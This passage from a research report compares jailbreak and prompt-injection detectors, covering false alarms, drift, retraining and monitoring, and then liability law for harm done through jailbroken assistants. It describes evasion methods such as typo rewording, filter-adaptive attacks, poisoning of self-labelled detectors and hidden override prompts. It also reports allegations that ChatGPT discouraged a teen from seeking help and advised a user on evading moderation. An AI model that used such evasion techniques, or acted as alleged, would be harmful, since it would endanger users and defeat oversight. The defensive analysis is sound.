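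Override prompts are closer to the attacks in the benchmark's separate prompt-injection test, where two dedicated detectors outperformed the general models. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%. The best general model caught 69.2%. Most of this gap comes from a set of English and German prompts whose injected instructions often ask for something harmless, while the general models checked for harm. On the other set, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% and PIGuard caught 99.0%.

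### Commercial products on plain requests

Waibl and colleagues also tested content filters on 1,100 harmful requests without jailbreak wrappers and 300 clearly harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, a free model from Alibaba, flagged 94.9% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. OpenAI's free moderation service flagged 74.1% of the harmful requests and 2.3% of the harmless ones. Microsoft's content filter, which is separate from its prompt-attack detector, flagged 52.9% and 1.7%, and it caught only 7% of the hacking requests. The Microsoft figures come from a single run.

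Lakera Guard flagged 89.6% of the harmful requests but also 20.3% of the harmless ones, so its false alarms aren't limited to prompts with odd wrappers. At that rate, about one in five customers would have an ordinary first message blocked. The test used Lakera's default policy, and other settings might produce fewer false alarms.

Independent comparisons like this one are rare. Waibl and colleagues note that the AI Guardrails Index, an earlier comparison of 24 systems, comes from a vendor whose products lead most of its categories. Their own results are also limited, because the general models date from 2025 and early 2026, and the jailbreak figures come from one run with no multi-turn attacks or real customer traffic.

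### Why Prompt Guard's scores differ so much

Meta's Prompt Guard shows how far results for a single product name can diverge.

| Test | Version | Attacks in the test | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 1 | Jailbreaks from a dataset not used in training | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Xin and colleagues | 1 | Plain harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Meta, private English test | 2 | Attempts to override instructions | 97.5% | 1% |
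| Fomin | 2 | Jailbreak prompts from mixed datasets | 48.5% | – |
| Waibl and colleagues, public prompts | 2 | Jailbreak prompts shared by users | 93.1% | – |
| Waibl and colleagues, all jailbreak sets | 2 | Harmful requests in jailbreak wrappers | 52.2% | 31.0% |
| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | 2 | Injected instructions | 58% | under 1% |

One cause is the detector's version. Version 1 has an "injection" class that could cover ordinary messages, because almost any request to a chatbot is an instruction. Version 2 doesn't have this class.

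The rule for turning scores into flags matters as much. Suppose version 1 gives a customer's request a probability of 0.15 for benign, 0.80 for injection and 0.05 for jailbreak. The request passes if the tester counts only the jailbreak probability, as Meta recommends for users' messages, but is flagged if the tester treats everything except "benign" as an attack. Xin and colleagues don't say which rule they used, but counting the injection class would easily account for a false-positive rate of 100%.

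Studies also differ in what they count as a correct answer. If Prompt Guard 2 flags a prompt that asks a harmless question but also tells the model to drop all its rules, the flag is correct under Meta's definition, which covers any attempt to override instructions. It is a false positive under Waibl and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the prompt requests.

Finally, detection rates depend on the type of attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught none of Waibl and colleagues' encoded prompts and under 3% of the harmful requests placed among innocent questions and answers. Neither type looks much like an attempt to override the model's instructions, and these types pull the detector's average far below its rate for public prompts. A deployer should therefore compare products using the results that match its own traffic and its own definition of an attack, rather than a detection rate reported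 without those details.

### How the word "ignore" becomes a flag

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks in its training data from the harmless messages. If "ignore" appears mostly in attacks, the classifier can do well in training by relying on that word, without learning what an attack is. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls the resulting false alarms "over-defense". In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. A widely used detector from the company Protect AI put most of its weight on "ignore" and flagged the question.

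Shire and Kim saw this directly in their simplest classifier, which adds up a score for each word in a message. Each score is the word's learned weight times a measure of its prominence in the message. Words such as "disregard", "instructions", "directives" and "system" had weights between about 4 and 6. A word with a weight of 5 and a prominence of 0.3 adds 1.5 to the total, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about 4.5 (e to the power 1.5). Two or three such words are often enough to flag a message.

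The classifier also mistakenly flags messages from people who are trying to prevent attacks. It gave an 85% probability of being an attack to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking, and 72% to a question about why a certain override phrase is risky. Shire and Kim can trace the cause of these false alarms only in this classifier, but their two more complex classifiers had the same kind.

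### The NotInject test

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure how often detectors block harmless messages by mistake. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless messages. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. The same model then wrote 339 harmless sentences: 113 with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers checked every sentence by hand.

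The table shows their 2024 results, with separate sets of ordinary harmless messages and of attacks for comparison.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless messages flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
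| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Li and Liu compare the scores with random guessing, but NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. The last column is therefore needed to interpret the scores. Llama Guard 3 did best on NotInject largely because it screens for harmful content and doesn't flag most injections.

The researchers trained their own detector, InjecGuard, and then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had a model write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. This reduced the false alarm rate on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the detection rate rose slightly.

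The repair worked for trigger words but evidently not for other superficial signs of an attack. PIGuard, a later version of InjecGuard, flagged 94% of the harmless persona-type prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test.

NotInject results from 2026 are much better, though detectors that learn from public data may by now have seen the test. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found that IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard the rate rose from zero to 3.5%. Their own detector flagged none. It scores how well the whole message x fits each label,

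s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

and flags the message if s is above 0. Every word contributes to both terms, so a few suspicious words have less influence on the verdict. But the same detector still flagged 12% of the harmless prompts in another test, which includes questions such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard, one of the most accurate detectors in the study, flagged 23% of them.

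Extending a detector to catch reworded attacks can bring back false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a pattern-based detector that flagged 3 of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. After its developers added a component that also matches synonyms, it flagged 13. The new component flagged harmless sentences that combined a verb like "show" with a noun like "instructions", such as a request for the instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

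### Who gets blocked

Security staff are the clearest case, because they quote attacks and discuss system prompts in their work. A bank's fraud team would have similar trouble with a content filter. The harmless requests that filters flagged in Xin and colleagues' test include questions about accessing a cash machine remotely, the history of bombs and the most common methods of suicide, as well as a request concerning a poem about the Holocaust. A technician might well ask the first, and historians, teachers and people who work in suicide prevention have good reasons to ask about the other subjects, although reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether every request is harmless.

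There is less evidence about false alarms for clinicians. Li and Liu warn that NotInject may underestimate false alarms in health care and finance because it has few specialized messages. Shire and Kim found that one of their classifiers raised few false alarms on medical texts, but that classifier looks for injected instructions. A filter that looks for dangerous content is more likely to block a doctor. During the hantavirus outbreak, for example, Claude's guardrails stopped disease researchers.

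False alarms can also stop an assistant when its user has written nothing unusual. Many assistants look up records through software tools, and some deployers run a detector on the results to catch indirect prompt injection. Liu found that Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool results on two benchmarks. A typical false alarm was a message confirming a password. One flag can halt a task, so the detector would have stopped 69.1% of tasks on the first benchmark. Prompt Guard 2 flagged under 1% of the same tool results. A bank that tested Protect AI's detector only on customers' emails could therefore greatly underestimate how often it would stop the bank's assistant.

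## What happens when the prompts change?

Detectors miss more jailbreak prompts as the prompts change, and how many more depends on the kind of change. Light rewording defeats exact matching almost completely and can also change how a trained classifier labels a prompt. Gradual drift in the prompts people share lowers a detector's performance by a few percentage points within a year if it isn't retrained, and regular retraining can prevent most of that drop. Attackers who adapt their prompts to a detector lower its performance far more.

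### Rewording a known prompt

Shen and colleagues automatically reworded well-known jailbreak prompts and tried them on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which by then refused most of the originals. The most effective prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time in its original wording. Random typing errors raised this to 51.7% when they affected 1% of the words, 77.8% at 5%, and 85.7% at 10%. The average prompt's success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8% with errors in 5% of the words, but only to 27.9% with errors in 10%, perhaps because the errors had started to spoil the prompts themselves. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to find one that worked better than the original.

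OpenAI never disclosed what had changed in that version, so the test can't show whether the typing errors got past a separate detector or the model's own training. But a detector that looks for exact copies of stored prompts would miss nearly every reworded one. If each word of a 400-word prompt has a 1% chance of an error, the whole text stays unchanged with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. With a 10% chance per word, that probability is practically zero.

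Matching against a list of short phrases works better when errors are random. If each word has a 10% chance of being changed, a three-word phrase survives with probability 0.9³, or 73%. If a DAN prompt repeats the phrase four times, at least one copy survives more than 99% of the time, but someone who renames the character removes all four copies at once.

Trained classifiers are also sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open detectors that judge a model's answers. A language model rephrased each answer, and versions that changed its meaning were discarded. Of the answers a detector had confidently judged unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one rephrasing that it judged safe. Of those it had confidently judged safe, under 1% had a rephrasing that changed the verdict. The unsafe group was probably small, since the results include figures as round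 as 50%, 60% and 75%. The study didn't test users' prompts.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each detector to give all n versions of an answer about the same score, by minimizing

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the probability that version i is safe and p̂ is a shared target. Using the average score as the target made the detectors lean towards "safe", so the researchers chose a lower target when a few versions scored much safer than the rest. The training cut the average rate of changed verdicts for the larger Llama Guard from 44.5% to 24.7% and slightly raised its accuracy. But when the researchers rewrote answers in unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon, the retrained detector wrongly flagged safe answers more often than before.

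### Drift in the public prompts

New prompts take time to reach the places deployers are likely to look. In Shen and colleagues' collection, families of prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to websites. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A library that copies prompts only from websites will be late to add such a family.

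*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how this drift affects a detector. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. The harmless messages come from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreak prompts come from Shen and colleagues' collection, which the team relabeled because many entries were stories written for one purpose or weren't jailbreaks.

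The other 3,000 are simulated. The researchers took 76 reusable prompts from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten a day. Let vᵢ be the upvotes minus the downvotes for prompt i. The chance of drawing it was φᵢ / Σφⱼ, where

φᵢ = max(vᵢ, 0) for simulated novices, who use whatever is popular, and

φᵢ = max(dvᵢ/dt, 0) for simulated experienced users, who follow what is gaining votes.

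The team then combined each reusable prompt with a harmful request.

A language model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned as a detector on the first month of data and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This loss is modest for a year in which the popular prompts changed repeatedly, probably because new prompts reused so many parts of old ones. The simulation may also understate real drift, since each of the 76 prompts appears about 40 times on average.

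### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label every message each week would be far too expensive. Piet and colleagues instead let the detector supply the labels:

1. People label the first month of messages, and the developers train the detector on them.
2. The detector classifies the next week's messages.
3. The developers add those messages to the training data, treating the detector's verdicts as correct, and train a new version on everything collected so far.
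4. The new version classifies the following week, and the cycle repeats.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the overall detection rate from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as weekly retraining with human labels.

The method works under slow drift because a slightly changed prompt still shares enough with earlier prompts for the detector to recognize it. For example, if a new DAN variant keeps the ban on refusing but has an unfamiliar backstory, the detector flags it because of the ban, and retraining then adds the backstory to what the detector recognizes. If next month's variant keeps that backstory but drops the ban, the detector can still catch it.

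This retraining process fails when an attack technique is completely new. The researchers tested the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from its data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. If such attacks became common, the detector would label most of them harmless, and each retraining would train the next version to let them through.

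The method also needs a good start. The table shows detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labeled data at the start | Retraining interval | No retraining | Detector's own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

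With only a week of human labels and infrequent retraining, the detector's own labels were worthless. Retraining only on the half of the messages that the detector was least sure about, in order to save money, lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, presumably because those messages were the most likely to have wrong labels.

Anyone who can send messages can also influence the training data. An attacker could poison the detector by sending many messages that resemble attacks but get past it, so that the next version learns to treat their features as harmless. Someone could also cause false alarms on ordinary wording and so teach the detector to block customers. Piet and colleagues saw no such damage, but they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. A deployer that uses this method should at least keep a human-labeled test set that never enters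 training, and use it to compare each new version with the old one.

### Active monitoring

To find new techniques, Piet and colleagues added a slower check that ignores what a prompt looks like and tests what it does. A reusable jailbreak should work with many different payloads, so the system separates the two and tries the wrapper again:

1. It checks the assistant's answer with OpenAI's moderation service and continues only if the service flags the answer as harmful.
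2. A language model separates the payload from the text around it. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapper, each from a different category of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. It counts the categories of harm in the ten answers and reports a jailbreak if there are at least five.

Counting categories prevents the common mistake of crediting a prompt for requests the model didn't answer. If a long story was written for one request, the model may ignore the new request and answer the original one again. All ten answers are then harmful, but they belong to the same category, so the story scores only 1.

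Active monitoring detected 95.9% of the jailbreak prompts that had produced harmful answers, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 51% and 79% of the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector. Active monitoring's false alarms included harmless messages with words such as "wound" and plain harmful requests that the model had answered without any jailbreak.

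The check runs after the model has answered, so it can't stop the first use of a new prompt. It suits a team that looks for new attacks and adds confirmed ones to the training data. A bank would also have to replace the moderation service with an output filter for its own rules, such as a ban on stock tips.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Xin and colleagues ran a small test of attacks that deliberately adapt to a filter. They used an automatic attack program against Mistral 7B, with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter. The program succeeded 97.6% of the time without the filter and 28.4% of the time with the filter but no adaptation. When the program also took the filter's verdicts into account, it succeeded 88.3% of the time, and the average number of rounds per attack rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

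The filter therefore lowered the attack success rate by 69 percentage points when attacks weren't designed to evade it, but by only 9 points when they were. Xin and colleagues call the test preliminary because it covers one filter and one small model. A stronger filter might block more of the adapted attacks, as Anthropic's did against paid attackers who could adapt freely.

A second detector helps mainly while attackers aren't targeting it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, took 49 attacks that a program had optimized until one detector scored them as safe. Llama Guard, which the program had not targeted, flagged 37 of them. In a separate test with two closely related detectors, an attacker with full access who targeted both evaded them on 11 of 20 prompts. Both samples are small, and few attackers have full access to a bank's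 detectors, but the results suggest that a deployer should keep its detectors' scores and thresholds private.

### Updating a detector in production

The easiest update is to add new prompts to a library. GuardrailAgent, the system from Chang and colleagues, does this automatically at an interval the deployer sets, such as weekly or monthly. Detectors can also learn known templates quickly through retraining. A detector described in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed two updates to reach its best performance on AIM, another well-known persona prompt, and did not get worse at recognizing familiar messages.

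In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the best account of regular retraining in production. Some of them work for Sangfor, the security company that sells the detector. In their system, a person must confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps every example that the current detector classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. It then trains a new version of the detector on these and all the data kept from earlier rounds.

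Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Each of the six rounds the researchers describe in detail took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. The researchers keep the human confirmation step because it makes the process "hard to poison".

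One of these updates mainly fixed false alarms. The March version had flagged 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also 66.9% of harmless ones. After retraining, the detector flagged 97.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.7% of the harmless ones. The harmless examples used in retraining had made the detector less likely to flag a prompt for role-play alone.

### Finding changes in the traffic

A detector that is getting worse gives no warning, because nobody knows the right answers for live traffic. Staff therefore have to read some messages, and Ming and colleagues select ones unlike anything in the training data. The novelty score of message x is its average distance from its ten nearest training examples,

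s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(x, x′))

where the cosine compares the two embeddings. The system groups the highest-scoring messages and sends a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. By contrast, *AdaptiveGuard* depends on an automatic check for unusual prompts to start an update. When Ming and colleagues tried it on their six main threats, it never reacted to two of them, both kinds of misinformation in ordinary-looking text.

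Leong tested a cheaper signal, the distribution of the detector's scores. The monitor compares the last 100 scores with a reference set and raises an alarm when the gap

D = max |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

is too large. F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes in the test, about 40 messages after they began on average. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

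That test replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. A new jailbreak that makes up one message in 1,000 can change the underlying distribution by at most 0.001, which is too small for such a monitor to detect. The monitor is better suited to detecting the arrival of a new group of customers, which is a reason to reset the threshold.

The method in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* watches only attack prompts. For each known source of attacks, it computes

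p = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as unusual for that source as the new one) / (1 + number of stored prompts)

and averages −log p over the last ten prompts. If even the best-matching source fits badly three times in a row, the system sends all later prompts for closer review. Adding this to an existing detector flagged another 7 to 10 percentage points of the successful attacks. But the method recognized only 45.8% of unfamiliar sources, and a deployer would first have to separate the attacks from everything else.

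### Retesting after each change

Ming and colleagues release a new version of the detector only if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. F1 combines the detection rate d with precision q as 2dq / (d + q). Testing the old threats matters because an update against one family of attacks can weaken detection of others, as Tehabsim and colleagues found.

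A detector also needs retesting when the model changes, especially if it reads the model's activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated model updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier reads. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence dropped by only 14%. It made 72% of its errors with high confidence, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the failure.

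The researchers describe this noise as a shift of about 1°, but that seems far too low for their main test. Random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 0.6 of the embedding's length, which shifts it by roughly 30°. The test therefore can't show that a small model update would ruin a probe. Their advice to retrain such classifiers with every model update is still sensible, since a new version may represent the same message differently. A bank that uses a hosted model should ask its provider for notice of updates, so it can test the new version with its detectors before customers use it.

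## Who is liable to a harmed person when a jailbroken assistant misbehaves?

A customer who gets a harmful answer without having manipulated the assistant has the best claim, usually against the deployer. The user who wrote the jailbreak prompt has a much weaker one. A third party hurt by what that user obtained must first show that the company owed a stranger any duty. No judgment on damages for harm from a jailbroken assistant is known, so the best guides are one decision about an ordinary chatbot mistake, several pending lawsuits and two new laws.

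### What a claimant has to prove

A harmed person can bring three main kinds of claim, though the details vary between countries and between US states:

- **Contract.** The business broke a promise to the claimant. This rarely helps a stranger, who has no agreement with the business.
- **Negligence.** The business owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it by being careless, and so caused the harm. If the harm came from believing a false statement, the claim is negligent misrepresentation, and the claimant must also have relied on the statement reasonably.
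- **Product liability.** A defective product caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

The claimant's own fault can reduce the damages or defeat the claim. Under California's Civil Code, people are liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person caused the injury, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*. If a jury there found that a customer lost $10,000 and was 30% at fault, she would receive $7,000.

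The bank in the earlier example forbids its assistant to recommend investments. One user gets a share tip by making the assistant play a character with no rules, and loses money on the tip. Another customer asks an ordinary question, but the assistant reads a web page containing an attacker's hidden override prompt and recommends the attacker's share. A third person receives a convincing scam letter, which a fraudster got from the assistant with a jailbreak prompt, and sends the fraudster money. The assistant broke the bank's rules each time, but the three people have very different claims.

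### The customer who did not write the prompt

The closest decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

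Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated this as negligent misrepresentation:

- **Duty.** Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service, so it had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
- **Breach.** The airline had not taken that care. The correct page was no excuse, because the airline couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
- **Reliance.** Moffatt believed the chatbot, and had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
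- **Causation.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.
- **Damages.** Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and should have paid 979.48, so the airline owed the difference of 650.88, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also rejected a defense based on the airline's contract terms because the airline had not produced them, so the decision doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

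The *Moffatt* decision also has limited authority. In the paper *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. More importantly, the case did not involve a manipulated chatbot.

If an attacker had hidden an override prompt in something the chatbot read, the customer's case on duty and reliance would probably be the same, since the customer would see only the answer. Breach would be harder to prove. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, whereas a bank could describe its precautions and argue that a careful company might still have missed the attack. The bank could also blame the attacker for the loss. A court might reject that argument if the bank should have guarded against this kind of attack, and override prompts have been public since 2022.

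The customer's own fault would matter mainly if she ignored a plain warning or an obviously strange answer. She could reasonably believe a bank's assistant about the interest rate on a savings account, but she would have less reason to move her savings into an unknown company because the assistant suddenly told her to.

### The user who wrote the prompt

In December 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to describe each answer as a binding offer. He then offered a dollar for a large SUV, and the chatbot agreed. No court is known to have ruled on the supposed sale.

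The buyer would have had a weak contract claim. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have understood, and because this buyer had dictated the assistant's words himself, he could hardly have believed that the dealer meant to sell the car for a dollar. A customer who asked an honest question and got a plausible discount would have a much stronger claim, closer to Moffatt's.

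In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD, frustrated that its chatbot couldn't help with a parcel, got it to swear and write a poem criticizing the company. DPD disabled the AI part of the chatbot. The customer lost nothing because of the poem, so he had no damages to claim. In both incidents a user easily embarrassed a business, but neither tested who pays when someone suffers a real loss.

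The user who obtained a share tip from the bank's assistant did suffer a loss. He would have difficulty establishing reliance, because he knew he had told the assistant to abandon the bank's rules. The bank would still need to show that the jailbreak prompt made a difference. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 usually gave financial advice without a jailbreak prompt. If the assistant would have given the same tip in response to a plain question, the user's manipulation explains much less of the loss.

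Reliance matters less when the harm is an injury or a death, as in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the most important pending case about a user's own conduct. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help and assisted with a suicide note, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. On breach, they allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

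OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (filing summarized in Kang (2025), *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company pointed out that its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to get around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists OpenAI's defenses as lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

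Showing that ChatGPT did not cause the death would defeat the claim, but showing that the user was partly at fault might only reduce the damages. Misuse is usually a defense to product liability only when the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A provider that reruns known jailbreaks on each new model, as OpenAI now does, would find it hard to argue that it never expected users to try them. Section 230 does not clearly apply because the model wrote the answers, although a defendant might argue that a user who dictates the answer has provided the content.

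A user's breach of the terms of use may entitle the company to close the account, but a court still has to decide whether the company took reasonable care and how much of the blame belongs to the user. A minor can often cancel a contract, too. According to Gizmodo, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling on whether getting around the safeguards defeats or reduces a user's claim. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated this case with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI, and the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put challenges to the complaints on hold. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability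 cases* (2026).

The court may also have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against another chatbot company proceed (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In social media litigation, a California judge held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them. Losing the product argument would therefore not necessarily end the Raines' case.

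### The third party

A harmed third party usually didn't see the assistant's answer and did nothing wrong, so reliance and the claimant's own fault rarely matter. The dispute is mostly about duty and causation, because another person chose to do the harm. American courts generally don't require a company to protect people from someone else's crime unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

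OpenAI is relying on that principle in lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026. Victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. By September the number of claims had grown to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*), and OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

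OpenAI argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also points to over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 500 replies that advised the user to seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The refusals help OpenAI argue that it didn't breach a duty, but they could weaken its argument that it had no duty, because they also show how often its systems reacted to what she wrote.

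IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, recounts two press reports. The first said that OpenAI had flagged and banned a user's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence, and that its staff had discussed whether to call the police. The second alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's content moderation. If the second is right, OpenAI would find it harder to blame her alone for getting around its safeguards.

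On causation, OpenAI says that after a series of safe replies she complained about the new models and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This suggests that she could have found help elsewhere, but it doesn't show that earlier answers made no difference.

Other cases differ in how much OpenAI allegedly knew. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* says she reported to the company, by name, a man who was using ChatGPT to write fake clinical reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes her claim that OpenAI knew he was breaking its usage policies and chose not to intervene.

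In April 2026 a judge in that case ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The temporary order did not settle whether OpenAI owed her damages.

The same month, a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* to wait for similar cases in state court. The case concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. According to the Daily Journal, the judge noted that liability for failing to warn depends on the risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

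None of these cases depends on a DAN-style prompt. If one did, the company could argue that the user's deception hid the danger. The victim could reply that the company's detector had flagged the account, which would make it harder for the company to deny that it knew of the danger.

The person who received the scam letter written by the bank's assistant has a harder case than the shooting victims. He relied on the fraudster's letter, not on anything the bank told him, and he lost only money. Courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, but it normally applies only when the defendant made the statement to someone who could be expected to rely on it.

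### California's law on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers both providers and deployers, and in California it rules out much of what Air Canada argued.

The law expressly keeps other defenses, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of any other person or company. The bank can therefore argue that a user manipulated its assistant into recommending a share, though not that the assistant decided to do so by itself. The claimant still has to prove every part of the claim.

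The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", though its boundary may be hard to draw in practice. A provider might argue that nobody could have predicted how its model would respond to a new jailbreak prompt. The law allows arguments about foreseeability, but this one comes close to blaming the model. The argument is weaker if the prompt has been public for years.

### The EU's new product liability rules

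The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can make an existing system count as a new product.

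**Software and information.** Software, including AI systems, is a product under the directive even if customers only use it online, but information is not. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the rules, give the content of e-books and media files as examples of information. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as software or information. A patient could argue that an assistant whose safety limits fail is malfunctioning software. The manufacturer could reply that the patient was harmed by following bad information, as a reader of a bad medical book might be.

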